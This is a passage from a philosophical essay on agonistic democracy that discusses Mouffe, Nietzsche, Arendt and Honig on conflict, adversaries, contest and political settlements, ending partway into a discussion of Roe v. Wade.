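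Mouffe takes a further argument against consensus from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People can follow a procedure only if they already share many habits and judgements about how to apply it. Two people who agree to "hear both sides" may still disagree about who counts as a side and what counts as hearing. Mouffe concludes that no procedure is purely neutral, because each one reflects the ethical commitments of the way of life in which it developed. Here she agrees with Cohen against Hampshire, who hoped to keep fair procedure apart from disputes about the good. She also thinks Habermas's ideal discussion is impossible in principle as well as in practice, because the particular ways of life that prevent perfect impartiality are also what enable people to talk to each other at all. She illustrates this with Wittgenstein's image of a walker on perfectly smooth ice, who cannot move because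 there is no friction.

### How an enemy becomes an adversary

Mouffe calls an adversary "a legitimate enemy", someone whose ideas we fight, even fiercely, but whose right to defend them we accept. She thinks liberals see adversaries as mere competitors, who want the same offices and would leave the distribution of power in society much as it is. Adversaries in her sense have incompatible plans for changing that distribution, and one side has to lose.

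On Mouffe's account, the hostility persists in a different form. She borrows an image from the writer Elias Canetti, who compared parliament to two armies that have given up killing. The parties threaten and insult each other until a count of votes shows both sides who has won, and the losers survive to fight again.

Mouffe thinks adversaries must share an allegiance to liberty and equality for all, which she calls the ethico-political principles of liberal democracy. They still disagree about what these principles mean and how to put them into practice. She calls this combination a "conflictual consensus". In the abortion dispute, one side may appeal to a woman's liberty and her equal standing with men, and the other to the equal protection of every human life. Each side can recognise that the other shares its principles and still think the other badly misinterprets them. Conservatives,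 social democrats, neoliberals and radical democrats disagree in the same way over the economy.

Mouffe does not expect argument to settle such disagreements. She compares changing sides to a conversion, like a scientist's move to a new theory that changes what counts as a good question. Adversaries may also compromise, but she regards compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". Hampshire viewed compromise more favorably and thought it was often the best thing available.

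Mouffe thinks agreement on principles is not enough without feeling. In her view, people become democrats by identifying with democratic movements and taking part in their practices, and philosophical proofs that democracy is rational do little to help. She therefore wants passion to have a place in public life, and wants political parties to give people a "we" to belong to. In practice she favours a left-wing populism that directs people's anger at the multinationals and financial corporations she thinks sustain the present economic order, rather than at immigrants, as right-wing populists often do.

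Mouffe also argues that voters need real alternatives. She takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea of a "splitting of the summit", a clear difference between the proposals of the government and the opposition. Where the main parties offer the same policies, she expects people to look for identities elsewhere, often in extremist movements. Her example is France in 2012, where the Occupy protests hardly caught on even though camps appeared in Germany, which had a stronger economy. She attributes this to the left-wing presidential campaign of Jean-Luc Mélenchon, which gave many young people a way to pursue their demands through the election. This is a plausible reading of one case, but other differences between the two countries might also explain it.

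### Who remains an enemy

In *For an Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe still keeps the category of the enemy for those who reject the democratic "rules of the game". A party that campaigns to abolish elections is an enemy in this sense, but one that wants to cut welfare or ban abortion is an adversary, as long as it accepts that its opponents may campaign to reverse the change.

Mouffe insists that this limit is political and that nobody should present it as a requirement of morality or reason. One reason is that the people who draw the line are responsible for that choice, and if they claim that reason required it, they hide the choice and put it beyond challenge. In a passage that Jones quotes, she says that the frontier between legitimate and illegitimate should "remain contestable" because it is political.

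Her other reason is that moral condemnation makes conflicts worse. In *Agonistic Politics in a Multipolar World* (2010), Mouffe discusses European parties that respond to the far right with a *cordon sanitaire*, an agreement never to cooperate with it. She complains that these parties lump neo-Nazis together with populist parties of very different kinds and then set "the good democrats" against "the evil extreme right". She argues that an opponent described as evil cannot be debated and can only be an enemy to eradicate. She would rather ask why people vote for far-right and populist parties and offer those voters a better alternative.

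This is good advice about tactics, but the distinction between a political and a moral limit is hard to maintain. Thaler (2010), in *The Illusion of Purity*, argues that wanting to turn enemies into adversaries already reflects a moral judgement that violence and aggression are wrong. Mouffe could accept this and say that a limit is political because particular people drew it and can redraw it, whatever their moral reasons. This would make her position more consistent, but also closer to that of the liberals she criticises, who can equally admit that people may revise their constitutions.

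Her own language sometimes hides the choice too. She writes that those who reject the rules "exclude themselves", but somebody else had to decide that their views broke the rules. It is also unclear who may contest the limit. If only members of the political community may challenge it, the people with the strongest complaint have no standing to make it.

Jones raises a practical question that Mouffe left open in a 2011 lecture at the University of Kent. She suggested that people who reject liberty and equality should be excluded, but did not make clear whether she meant their views or the people themselves. The difference matters a great deal, because a theocrat whose views are kept off the agenda can still vote. Jones thinks that a democracy can usually leave such people alone. The Amish and the Hutterites in North America live largely apart from the wider society, and their refusal to take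 part threatens nobody. He would allow the state to act only if so many people refused that they endangered the stability of the whole society.

### A good that cannot be reached

At the end of *For an Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe writes that pluralist democracy is "a good that only exists as good so long as it cannot be reached". She says it would disintegrate at the moment it was fully realised. Her reasoning seems to be that pluralist democracy promises liberty and equality to all while letting citizens disagree about what these require, so fulfilling the promise completely would mean settling that question once and for all, with everyone included and persuaded. No disagreement would then remain, and the democracy would no longer be pluralist.

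The paradox holds only if complete success would end disagreement. A more modest democrat might say that pluralist democracy is complete when everyone can contest decisions on equal terms, and that this state could last indefinitely. Mouffe could reply that people also dispute what counts as "equal terms". Some think that limits on campaign spending make elections more equal, and others think that they restrict free speech, so no arrangement will look like complete success to everybody. This is a fair reply, but it makes the paradox depend on her earlier argument that no consensus includes everyone, so the paradox does not separately support that argument.

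The paradox may show that nobody can escape conflict without showing that conflict is good. Much of what Mouffe says supports only the weaker conclusion, that conflict is inescapable. She also protects this conclusion from counterexamples, writing that when adversaries stop disagreeing, this "does not prove that antagonism has been eradicated". Her claim is then that antagonism is always possible, as fire is in a city of wooden houses. The danger of fire may be permanent, and a fire brigade may be essential, but nobody has a reason to be glad of the danger.

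Mouffe also wants the stronger conclusion. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict* she says that conflict in democratic societies "cannot and should not be eradicated", and the "should not" needs its own justification. In another passage that Jones quotes, she calls pluralism an "axiological principle", meaning something to value and encourage, whereas Rawls treats it mainly as a fact. But valuing plurality does not by itself commit her, or other agonists, to valuing conflict. Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, argues that pluralism alone cannot support an agonistic account of politics and that agonists rely on further moral commitments.

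For Mouffe, one such commitment is to the survival of democracy. Horváth (2018), in *Between conflict and consensus*, finds that conflict matters in her theory as an instrumental good, because it gives people democratic positions to identify with and so helps the democratic order to last. Mouffe also says that modern democracy is distinctive because it recognises conflict as legitimate and refuses to suppress it. If so, conflict is also a constitutive good, since it is a necessary part of modern democracy and is valuable if modern democracy is. The paradox does not give someone who would rather live under a wise king a reason to prefer democracy.

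Nothing in Mouffe's argument implies that conflict is good in itself, and her vocabulary suggests that she does not think it is. She writes of "taming" passions and "defusing" hostility, which would be odd ways to treat something she valued for its own sake. Her distinction between antagonism and agonism explains how conflict can be impossible to eliminate and still need protection. In her view, antagonism will always be possible, but agonism depends on institutions that a government can close. If it closed them, hostility would remain and people would lose the legitimate ways of expressing it.

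### Against a single world order

Some cosmopolitan thinkers hope for a world republic in which all human beings are citizens with the same rights and duties. Mouffe argues that such a republic could exist only if one dominant power had erased differences and imposed its own conception of the world on the whole planet. Since that power would identify its interests with those of humanity, it would treat any disagreement as "an illegitimate challenge to its 'rational' leadership". She thinks attempts to spread a single Western model have already provoked violent reactions from societies whose own values are illegitimate under that model.

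Mouffe instead proposes a multipolar order of large regional units, each with its own institutions, in which people would accept several forms of democracy as legitimate. International bodies could still regulate relations between the regions, as long as they did not form a single centre of sovereignty. She expects conflicts to continue but to be less likely to become antagonistic, because no region would have to choose between giving up its way of life and becoming an "enemy of civilization".

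The argument that a truly universal community is impossible rests on Mouffe's claim that every "we" needs a "them", and shares that claim's weakness. Thaler jokes that citizens of the world would have only aliens to exclude. The argument that a single centre of power is dangerous does not depend on her claim. A ruler who has no rivals and is convinced of speaking for reason has little cause to see dissenters as anything but mistaken or wicked. A dissenter in one country can at least point to another that does things differently, or move there, but neither would be possible under a single world power.

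Thaler objects to a multipolar order because weaker powers would have to arm themselves heavily, probably with nuclear weapons, to balance the United States, and the result might be worse than American dominance. In a passage he quotes, Mouffe says the obstacles to such an order are "only of an empirical nature", but an arms race is a large empirical obstacle.

Thaler's main objection is that Mouffe's regions would need common rules. Within a state, she insists that adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality, since she rejects the idea that one state could contain conflicting principles of legitimacy. Between regions she wants much more latitude, including different understandings of human rights, so that the West cannot use human rights as an instrument of its hegemony. Thaler argues that without some shared standard, such as basic human rights, the regions would be in a state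 of nature, where each may resort to force whenever it likes.

Mouffe could answer by extending the idea of conflictual consensus. The regions might all accept human rights and a few rules against aggression, while still disputing what those rights require. Thaler leaves room for this, since he agrees that any list of rights will be the temporary result of political struggle. This answer would commit her to some universal norms after all, but not to a world government, so she could still argue against a single centre of power.

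### If adversaries share principles, why not consensus?

Mouffe's critics ask why people who can agree on liberty and equality cannot also agree on what those values mean. Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, renews his 2007 charge that she relies on the kind of consensus she calls impossible. He argues that she assumes democrats will agree on basic principles and on what counts as oppression. He adds that her claim that no universal rational consensus is possible is itself universal, and that she defends it with reasons and offers it to everyone. Knops calls this a performative contradiction, meaning that making the claim contradicts its content.

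The charge is weaker than it looks. Someone can argue that people will never all agree about abortion without implying that everyone will accept the argument. Unlike a law, a claim in political theory doesn't bind people who reject it, and Mouffe could limit her denial of consensus to political decisions. But she makes this defence harder by holding that everything we accept as objective about society is ultimately political, which seems to include her own theory.

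Fuat Gürsözlü, in a defence of Mouffe that Knops discusses, accepts that result. He reads agonistic democracy as one more hegemony, within which Mouffe can consistently speak of shared principles without claiming that they bind everyone. Allyn Fives objects that this leaves her with no standard for calling democracy better than its rivals. Mouffe can reply that she is addressing people who already care about liberty and equality, but this gives readers who are not yet convinced no reason to prefer democracy.

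Knops also argues that if some agreements are less partial than others, there must at least be a conceivable agreement that is the least partial of all, and that this would be a universal consensus. This doesn't follow, because the least partial agreement that people could reach might still leave some of them out.

Knops has a better argument about hegemony. To show that a consensus is hegemonic, a critic must show that it represents fewer people than its supporters claim. This means comparing it with the outlook of those it leaves out, and by doing so the critic begins to build a wider understanding that includes both. Knops describes the process as a series of predictions. One person speaks or acts expecting a certain response from another, gets a different one, works out what they had misunderstood, and tries again. Their view becomes less partial each time. Knops concludes that agonism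 describes one moment in this process, when a difference comes to light, and that deliberation then moves the process towards agreement.

Mouffe could accept most of this and still deny that the process ends in agreement. People can see that a new law leaves fewer citizens unheard than the old one without picturing one that would leave nobody unheard. Knops also treats successful prediction as agreement. After decades of debate, each side in the abortion dispute can predict the other's arguments very well, but they are no closer to agreeing on what the law should be.

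The shared principles do not make consensus inevitable, because they are too general to settle the cases that divide people. Jones compares them to the rules of chess, which players with different styles all accept. The comparison is too generous to Mouffe, because democrats constantly argue about what equality requires, while chess players do not argue during the game about how the bishop moves. She needs to explain how people can play together while they dispute the rules.

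Mouffe still differs less from the deliberative democrats than she suggests. Knops, like Mouffe, wants every actual agreement to stay open to question. The first chapter of *Deliberative Theory and Deconstruction* (2020) argues that she reads Habermas too narrowly, but grants that his demand for impartiality is a problem and that he says too little about the passions.

### What makes people stop being enemies?

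If two groups do not yet share any principles, however, Mouffe needs to explain how they come to accept each other as adversaries, and many critics think she never does. Jones points out that before two people can play chess, both must want to play and accept that they may lose. He also notes that Mouffe's approach has most to offer very deeply divided societies, which are the least likely to adopt it.

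The political theorist Eva Erman argues that people need some common understanding even to recognise what they are in conflict about, and that they acquire it by exchanging reasons. If she is right, deliberation comes before conflict, and Mouffe cannot treat it as a rival to her own model. Mouffe agrees that adversaries need common ground but, drawing on Wittgenstein, thinks they get it from shared practices such as voting, campaigning and sitting on committees together, and that arguments come later. This is plausible for citizens of a settled democracy, but less helpful where the two sides have few practices in common.

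John Dryzek is concerned with deeply divided societies, in which one group can affirm its identity only by denying another's. Mouffe wants people to bring their passions and identities into politics, yet they must also be flexible enough to undergo something like a conversion in how they see their opponents. Dryzek doubts that both can happen together, since people who feel that their identity is under attack tend to hold on to it more tightly. He would have them discuss particular needs, such as security or schooling, in forums at some distance from the struggle for control of the state. Boomsma (2018), in *The Pluralism of Agonistic Pluralism*, considers Erman, Dryzek and Knops together and concludes that they do not dispel Mouffe's view. A defender of Mouffe can reply to Dryzek that disputes over needs rarely stay free of identity for long. In Belfast, an argument about schools quickly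 becomes an argument about Catholics and Protestants. This reply shows how hard the problem is, but not that a passionate contest would solve it.

Mouffe's view has some historical support. Horváth recounts the historian Frank Ankersmit's explanation of how representative democracy arose in Europe after Napoleon, when societies had split into two irreconcilable camps. On this account, the enemies accepted representative government because they feared civil war, without first adopting common principles. It let them compromise and live "under the same political roof" without settling their quarrel.

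Sociologists have described how such an arrangement might develop. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024) draws on Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser, who argued that conflict creates ties between opponents. Through repeated fights, opponents have to deal with each other, learn what the other side wants, and often settle into rules that both follow. The article argues that Mouffe assumes a bond between adversaries without explaining how it forms, and that these theories could help her explain it. In *Theorizing democratic conflicts beyond agonism*, August and Westphal make a similar criticism and call for closer study of how conflicts escalate, calm down and sometimes end in reconciliation.

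If these accounts are right, adversaries may acquire a shared allegiance to liberty and equality by competing under common rules for a long time. Mouffe would then not have to explain how enemies come to share it before they start. But she would have to admit that adversaries often begin as enemies who have merely found the fight too harmful to continue. This would bring her close to Hampshire's view that people accept fair rules out of fear, and she would also face his difficulty with the strong man who is confident of winning.

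## Nietzsche and Arendt: contest as a source of excellence and freedom

Nietzsche thought the Greek cities dealt with a strong man who was confident of winning by sending him away, and he explained this practice with a theory of what contest is good for. In *The Human Condition*, Hannah Arendt (1958) also looked back to the Greek city, but she valued its public life mainly for the freedom people had in it.

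### The good and the destructive strife

Nietzsche's essay "Homer's Contest" begins with examples of Greek cruelty. Alexander the Great pierced the feet of a defeated commander and dragged him alive behind a chariot, much as Achilles had dragged Hector's corpse. Victorious cities killed all the men of a conquered city and sold the women and children. Nietzsche thinks the Greeks became civilised by finding another outlet for their cruel impulse, not by losing it.

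The other outlet was the good Eris, the kinder of Hesiod's two goddesses of strife. She works through envy. A man with no property sees a rich neighbour and hurries off to plough and plant, and potters resent other potters. The Greeks regarded envy as a gift from a kindly god. Nietzsche says that modern scholars wanted to strike out Hesiod's lines about resentment because they thought it could only come from the bad goddess.

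On this view, good and destructive strife may start from the same feeling but differ in how people act on it. Christa Davis Acampora (2003), in *‘The Contest Between Nietzsche and Homer’*, quotes a later passage in which Nietzsche describes an envious person faced with someone who stands out. The envious person can try either to push the other back down or to climb to the same height. Acampora calls these responses "forcing back" and "elevating above", and thinks they distinguish whole cultures as well as individuals.

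In Nietzsche's account, rivalry draws out excellence because another person's success is painful to watch and shows what a person can do. Each success then gives the next ambitious person something to surpass. The young Themistocles could not sleep for thinking of the fame Miltiades had won at Marathon, and he later developed a genius for politics in a long rivalry with Aristides. Plato wrote myths, dialogues and speeches partly to show that he could beat the sophists, dramatists and orators at their own crafts. Nietzsche imagines him saying that only the contest had made him a poet, a sophist and an orator.

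The ambition Nietzsche praises has limits. The Greek city encouraged a boy's selfishness but also restrained it. A boy who won a race dedicated his wreath to the gods of his city, and his teachers wanted him to develop whatever was most useful to Athens and least likely to harm it.

### Ostracism and the need for rivals

The people of Ephesus banished Hermodorus, explaining that none of them should be the best, and that anyone who was should be the best somewhere else. Nietzsche's explanation is that the contest would end if one man were the best. He accepts that cities later used ostracism as a safety valve, to get rid of party leaders who might attempt a coup. But he thinks its original purpose was to stimulate competition, because removing the outstanding man gave the others something to compete for again.

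This implies that a contest needs several rivals of comparable power. They need not be exactly equal, but each must have a real chance of beating the others, because someone who is sure to win or lose has no reason to try harder. Rivals also keep one another within bounds. Nietzsche writes that the Greeks' protection against a genius was "a second genius".

The rule protects the winner too. After Marathon, Miltiades was by far the most famous Athenian. He used the city's money and his reputation to pursue an old grudge against a man from Paros, and he died in disgrace. Nietzsche thinks Athens and Sparta ruined themselves in the same way after each came to dominate other Greeks.

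A contest needs limits and a judge as well as rivals of comparable power. Nietzsche mentions the civil war in Corcyra, where having a rival did not stop two factions from slaughtering each other. According to Raymond's (2014) review of her later book, *Contesting Nietzsche*, Acampora thinks the community supplies both the limits and the judge. It sets the criteria of excellence, applies the rules, watches the event and honours the victor. This partly answers the question Mouffe left open of how enemies become adversaries. They may not need to share principles at first if they both want a prize that only the community can give.

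Nietzsche's reading of ostracism is generous. The philosopher Heraclitus quoted the Ephesian saying in disgust and thought his fellow citizens had thrown out their best man from spite. By Nietzsche's own later distinction, banishing someone for being too good looks like a clear case of forcing back. A vote to banish does not show whether the voters acted from this motive or wanted to give others room to rise, as a defender could claim. Ostracism also works only while the citizens together are stronger than the person they want to expel, which would not be true of an AI controller.

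### What Nietzsche counts as the good

In "Homer's Contest," Nietzsche values contest mostly as a means to individual excellence and to the health of the city that benefits from it. Contest produces great statesmen and poets, and it gives people a harmless outlet for their cruel impulses. On this account, a city that could get the same results without rivalry would no longer need it.

Acampora finds a stronger claim in Nietzsche, that contest gave the Greeks a structure in which excellence could come to exist. Her main example is Homer. An old Greek saying held that the best thing for a human being is never to be born and the next best is to die soon. Homer's poems made a life of struggle look so glorious that dying soon seemed the worst thing of all. He gave the Greeks a new standard rather than only excelling by the existing one, and later poets and philosophers tried to replace his standard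 with their own.

If this is right, contest is a constitutive good, because it is part of excellence itself. The claim is plausible for poetry, since nobody can say what makes a tragedy great without referring to other tragedies. It is less plausible for running, because a fast runner is fast even when training alone.

*Contesting Nietzsche’s Agon* objects that Acampora's model makes Nietzsche too gentle. It argues that rivals in Nietzsche's sense negate and disempower each other as well as stimulate each other, and that these effects belong together. Acampora's own evidence supports part of the objection, since the epigraph to her chapter describes Xenophanes and Plato as wanting to overthrow Homer and inherit his fame. The loser of a contest over values may lose a great deal. If their neighbours learn to admire humility instead, people who have built their lives around courage in battle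 may no longer be admired for it.

Acampora contrasts Nietzsche with Friedrich Schiller and Wilhelm von Humboldt, who hoped that education would bring human powers into harmony. Nietzsche instead wanted a tension that people could keep renewing. This explains why he cared so much about the survival of the contest, and why he would have considered a final victory a disaster even if the best contestant won.

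### Plurality, action and appearing in public

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, Arendt became known for her 1951 study of the Nazi and Stalinist regimes. Her next book, *The Human Condition*, distinguishes three kinds of activity. Labour keeps people alive and never ends, like cooking and harvesting. Work makes things that last, such as tables and houses. Action is what people do directly with one another through words and deeds, as when someone starts a protest movement or speaks in an assembly.

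Action depends on what Arendt calls plurality, the fact that many people share the world and no two are the same. This differs from value pluralism, which is a view about goods. Plurality means that people are alike enough to understand each other and to plan for those who come after them, but different enough to need speech. Identical creatures could make do with signals for hunger or fear.

For Arendt, to act is to begin something that nobody could have predicted. She thinks everyone can do this because every birth brings a new person into the world. But other people can also act, and they will take up what someone begins, resist it or turn it into something else. So no one can control how an action turns out in the way a carpenter can control how a table turns out.

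Suppose a town meeting is debating whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. A farmer who has never spoken in public argues against the plan, although the compensation would make him rich. His neighbours already knew *what* he was: a farmer, a widower, a stubborn man, all qualities that many other people share. Now they learn something about *who* he is. Arendt thinks no list of qualities can capture who someone is, and that this becomes clear only in the story of the person's words and deeds. Others may see it before the farmer does. Arendt compares this identity to the *daimon* of Greek religion, a spirit that looks over a person's shoulder throughout life and is visible only to those the person meets.

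This is why people cannot show who they are alone or in just any company. In Arendt's view, excellence needs the formal presence of one's peers, and family or subordinates cannot take their place. If everyone at the meeting worked for the farmer and was afraid to answer him, he would risk nothing by speaking. The presence of others also assures people that they share a real world. The villagers see the valley as a home and the townspeople see it as a source of water, but each group can tell that the other is talking about the same valley.

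Arendt says that people reveal themselves where they are with others and "neither for nor against them". She does not say that they must oppose one another. In war, where people are only for their own side and against the enemy, she thinks speech turns into propaganda and reveals nobody. Her theory therefore rules out antagonism but leaves room for adversaries, who still belong to the same assembly, and for people who agree. The farmer would have shown who he was even if the whole meeting had ended up on his side, provided that others could have answered him and some might have disagreed.

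### When public questions become matters of administration

Arendt argues that people in modern societies have come to think of the nation as one enormous household with a single interest. She contrasts action with behaviour, which is doing what a rule or social pattern leads others to expect. If everyone has the same interest and behaves predictably, the only remaining questions are technical, and government turns into "pure administration".

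An administration could settle the reservoir question without a meeting. Engineers would calculate how much water the town needs, economists would put a price on the houses, and an official would sign the form. The decision might be the same one that the meeting would have reached, and it might be a good one. But several other things would follow:

- The villagers could supply information about their houses, but could not start anything new or show who they are by doing so.
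- They would lose their power, which Arendt thinks people have only while they act together and lose when they disperse.
- Everyone would come to see the valley in one way, as a volume of water and a cost.
- The villagers would have nobody to argue with. Arendt calls bureaucracy "rule by nobody" and warns that it can be among the most tyrannical forms of rule.

Arendt makes a similar complaint about good kings and tyrants, such as Peisistratus, who ruled Athens mildly, and Periander of Corinth, who even tried to abolish slavery. She objects that such governments "work too well". The ruler sends citizens home to mind their own business and looks after public affairs himself. She traces this idea of government back to Plato, who separated those who know what to do from those who carry it out, as in a household where the master gives orders and the slaves obey.

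She also predicts that the stability of such a regime will eventually cause it to lose its power. Her main objection, which does not depend on this prediction, is that citizens lose the chance to act even if the ruler never fails.

Some questions, such as how much chlorine makes water safe to drink, belong to administrators. An agonist could reserve public contest for conflicts over values. How much water a town needs would then be mostly a technical question, but whether to flood a village to get it would be a political one. Arendt draws the line differently, distrusting the entry of economic life into politics because she thinks concern with survival makes people behave alike. Yet disputes about wages and rents are often value conflicts, and leaving them to experts would replace politics with administration, the outcome she warns against.

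### What Arendt counts as the good

For Arendt, the good lies in the activity itself. She borrows Aristotle's idea of an activity, such as playing the flute, that leaves no product and whose whole point is the performance. In her account, political speech and action are like this, and their meaning does not depend on who wins. People are free in beginning something among others who are equally able to begin, so freedom is not a later reward. Acting among equals is therefore a final good, and plurality is a necessary part of it.

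Contest has a smaller place in Arendt's theory than some of her language suggests. She describes the Greek public realm as "fiercely agonal", where each man constantly had to prove himself the best. But she also calls the Greek idea of action "highly individualistic" and says it stressed self-display at the expense of everything else. She thinks the Greek effort to make the extraordinary an everyday event helps explain both the genius of Athens and its rapid decline.

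For Arendt, then, conflict over values is to be expected when different people are free to act in the same place, but she values the freedom itself. If the citizens of a free town happened to agree about everything for a year, they would lose nothing she cares about as long as any of them could still start something new in public. If a ruler produced the same agreement by closing the assembly, they would lose the most important part of public life. Nietzsche puts more emphasis on excellence, so a tyranny in which sculptors and poets competed brilliantly would preserve much of what he admired, but Arendt would find no political freedom in it.

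### A contest for the few?

Critics often call agonism elitist, and Nietzsche's writing clearly supports the charge. In a companion essay on the Greek state, he says that slavery belongs to the essence of a culture because most people have to toil so that a few can create. *Democratizing Nietzsche* criticises the political theorist Tracy Strong for basing a democratic politics on the early writings while passing over Nietzsche's rejection of social equality. It adds that this account of contest comes from Nietzsche by way of Arendt, and that Nietzsche himself placed contest within an aristocratic society.

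A democrat can still use Nietzsche's rule that a contest needs rivals of comparable power. By that rule, great differences in wealth and education damage a contest, and a city can correct them by strengthening the weak as well as by banishing the strong. Honig, who draws on both Nietzsche and Arendt, takes contest in a democratic direction. But the rule alone does not justify including everyone, since three equally strong rich families could satisfy it while competing for power over everyone else. The argument for including everyone has to come from a belief in equality, which Nietzsche did not share.

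Arendt is easier to defend. She observes that most people in history have had no place in public life, including slaves and foreigners in the ancient world and jobholders and businessmen in ours. But her theory gives no reason to exclude them, because everyone is born able to act. She notes that Homer called any free man who took part in the Trojan War a "hero". The courage she values is the courage to leave one's private hiding place and speak, and she thinks it may be greatest in someone who is otherwise a coward. Margaret Canovan, in her introduction to the book, points out that Arendt admired the citizens' councils of the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 and the American protests against the Vietnam War.

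The few Greeks who took part in politics had time for it because others did their labour. Machines could now do much of that labour, but Arendt feared that automation would free people from it after they had forgotten any higher activity to use that freedom for. The more serious problem is her wish to keep the needs of life out of politics. A tenant who stands up to complain about the rent is as brave as the farmer in the valley, and her theory should welcome both.

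### Politics as theatre

Another complaint is that these theories treat politics as a performance and judge it by how good it looks. Nietzsche tells a story that illustrates this. When a rival of Pericles was asked which of them was the better wrestler, he replied that even when he threw Pericles, Pericles would deny that he had fallen and would convince the people who had seen it. When the audience decides, a contest may reward the skill of seeming to win. This is awkward for Acampora's reading, in which the community judges the contest, because the community's judgment then limits how good the contest can be.

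Arendt is even more open to the charge. She calls theatre the political art above all others, and says that action should be judged only by its greatness, not by its motives or results. She cites Pericles' boast that Athens had left everlasting memorials of its good and evil deeds. By this standard, a magnificent speech in favour of a massacre might count as political action at its best, whereas Hampshire would at least have asked whether the intended victims had been heard.

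Arendt does have some defences. She says that power lasts only where people use words to disclose realities rather than hide their intentions, and do not use deeds "to violate and destroy". A liar or a butcher therefore does not act in the full sense. She also regards moderation as one of the chief political virtues, because people who act are always tempted to go too far. Canovan rejects the view that Arendt was recommending a life of heroic action, pointing out that much of the book concerns the dangers of action.

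These replies show that Arendt did not admire spectacle for its own sake, though they do not explain what is wrong with a politician who is honest, brilliant and cruel. She identifies something valuable in politics that other theorists tend to miss, but to decide what to do with it, citizens need moral standards from outside her theory.

### Would sport or art do as well?

Most of Nietzsche's contestants are runners, wrestlers, potters, musicians and playwrights, and many of them do not disagree about values. Two runners can compete fiercely because they agree on what counts as winning, which is also why philosophers who defend struggle for its own sake often use games as their model. So a society could end every dispute over abortion or religion and still have much of the excellence that Nietzsche praised.

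One reply, based on Acampora's reading, is that Homer was competing over values when he changed what the Greeks thought life was worth, which no footrace could have done. In her later book, as Raymond describes it, Nietzsche saw his own philosophy as a series of such contests, with Socrates, Saint Paul and Richard Wagner among his opponents. Inventing a new way to value life and making it attractive to others is a distinct kind of excellence, and people can hardly practise it where everyone agrees and always will. Raymond finds the emphasis on contest persuasive for the early Nietzsche, but less so for the later works.

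The reply is weak because the opponent can be dead. Nietzsche was struck by Xenophanes' fierce jealousy of Homer, who was long dead, and Nietzsche himself attacked Paul, who had lived eighteen centuries earlier. Philosophers in a perfectly settled society could likewise compete with the dead writers in their libraries. But a dead rival can only motivate people, not restrain them, and Miltiades came to ruin because no living Athenian was in a position to check him. Nietzsche's point about restraint is therefore more important for politics than his point about excellence.

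People might also try to carry on the contest inside themselves. Raymond reports that, on Acampora's account, Nietzsche thought Paul had done this by turning public rivalry into a private struggle against sin. Nietzsche considered this struggle unhealthy because the Christian was trying to destroy an opponent who was also himself. The inner conflict Hampshire describes is healthier, since both sides get a hearing, but nobody else gets a chance to answer.

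Arendt can concede most of the point about art, since she says that arts and crafts may flourish under a tyrant who leaves his subjects alone. Sport is a harder case for her, because athletes compete in public before their peers and often show a good deal of who they are. But a match usually changes nothing outside the ground, so the villagers could play football against the next valley every Saturday and still have no say in whether the water came.

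## Honig and Connolly: why no settlement should be final

Suppose the town meeting is held, everyone speaks, and the majority votes to flood the valley. The villagers have had the say Arendt wanted people to have, but they still have to leave their homes. Bonnie Honig built her account of politics around people like them. In *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics* (1993), she argued that every settlement leaves some claims and people behind, and that political contest should stay open for their sake. William Connolly, who helped supervise her doctorate, reached a similar conclusion by asking why people find those who differ from them so threatening. He taught for many years at Johns Hopkins University and died in February 2026, aged 88.

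### Virtue and virtù

Honig sorts political theories by the purpose they give politics. In passages that the blogger sumita-m (2007) quotes, she describes "virtue theories", which treat politics as the work of building consensus, keeping agreements and holding communities together. For these theorists, politics succeeds when resistance and struggle disappear. "Virtù theories" treat politics as a practice that disturbs settlements and keeps the contest going. *Virtù*, which has little to do with moral goodness, was Machiavelli's word for the boldness and skill with which people meet changing fortune.

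Among Honig's virtue theorists, Kant wanted people to adopt correct principles of right. Rawls wanted institutions whose fairness anyone could see from a suitably rational standpoint, and his critic Michael Sandel wanted people to recognise that they belong to a community with shared meanings. But Honig thinks they all assume that a good order suits the people who live under it, so citizens with the right institutions would feel less alienated and treat one another less cruelly. She counts Nietzsche and Arendt as virtù theorists, who deny that any institutions suit people so well.

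The contrast is useful but rough. It applies to Rawls mainly where he puts constitutional essentials beyond the reach of ordinary politics, because people badly served by those essentials then have nowhere to take their complaint.

### How a settlement produces misfits

Honig borrows the word "remainder" from Bernard Williams, who used it for the moral claim left over when someone can meet only one of two obligations. A woman who breaks a promise to a friend to drive a stranger to hospital does the right thing, but she still owes the friend something. Honig widens the term to cover whatever resists an attempt to organise people, whether by law, language or custom.

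She explains the change with an example from arithmetic. Dividing 100 by 11 gives 9 with a remainder of 1, but the 1 became a remainder only when somebody chose to divide by 11. According to sumita-m, Honig thinks Williams's usage makes the remainder look as if it had always been there, and she wants people to examine the process that produced it. She also thinks this makes tragic dilemmas less distinct from everyday life, since ordinary institutions produce remainders all the time.

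When people treat a political settlement as final, they tend to overlook the harm it does. Suppose a country with several languages decides that all its schools will teach in one of them. Within a generation, the law produces citizens who think, joke and apply for jobs in that language and find the arrangement natural. It also leads teachers to describe children who speak another language at home as slow. If everyone regards the language question as closed, they will look for the cause of these children's difficulties in the children or their parents, and perhaps offer extra lessons. Few will attribute the difficulties to the law.

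In *Emergency Politics*, Honig (2009) gives another reason why no people is ever ready to settle its affairs for good. Rousseau saw that only good citizens can make good laws, but that people become good citizens only by living under good laws. Honig thinks this problem comes up every day, and not only when a state is founded, as readers usually assume, because citizens are always both making laws and being shaped by them. They can never be sure that they have found the common good rather than what most of them happen to want.

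### *Roe v. Wade* as a settlement

In 1973 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protects a woman's right to an abortion. The ruling overrode the laws of most states and stood for almost fifty years.

People who thought abortion should be illegal could still vote for legislators who agreed with them, but those legislators could not pass a ban that judges would enforce. A writer in Law & Liberty complains that the Court had disenfranchised these citizens, and that legislators no longer had to answer for extreme bills because everyone knew the courts would block them.

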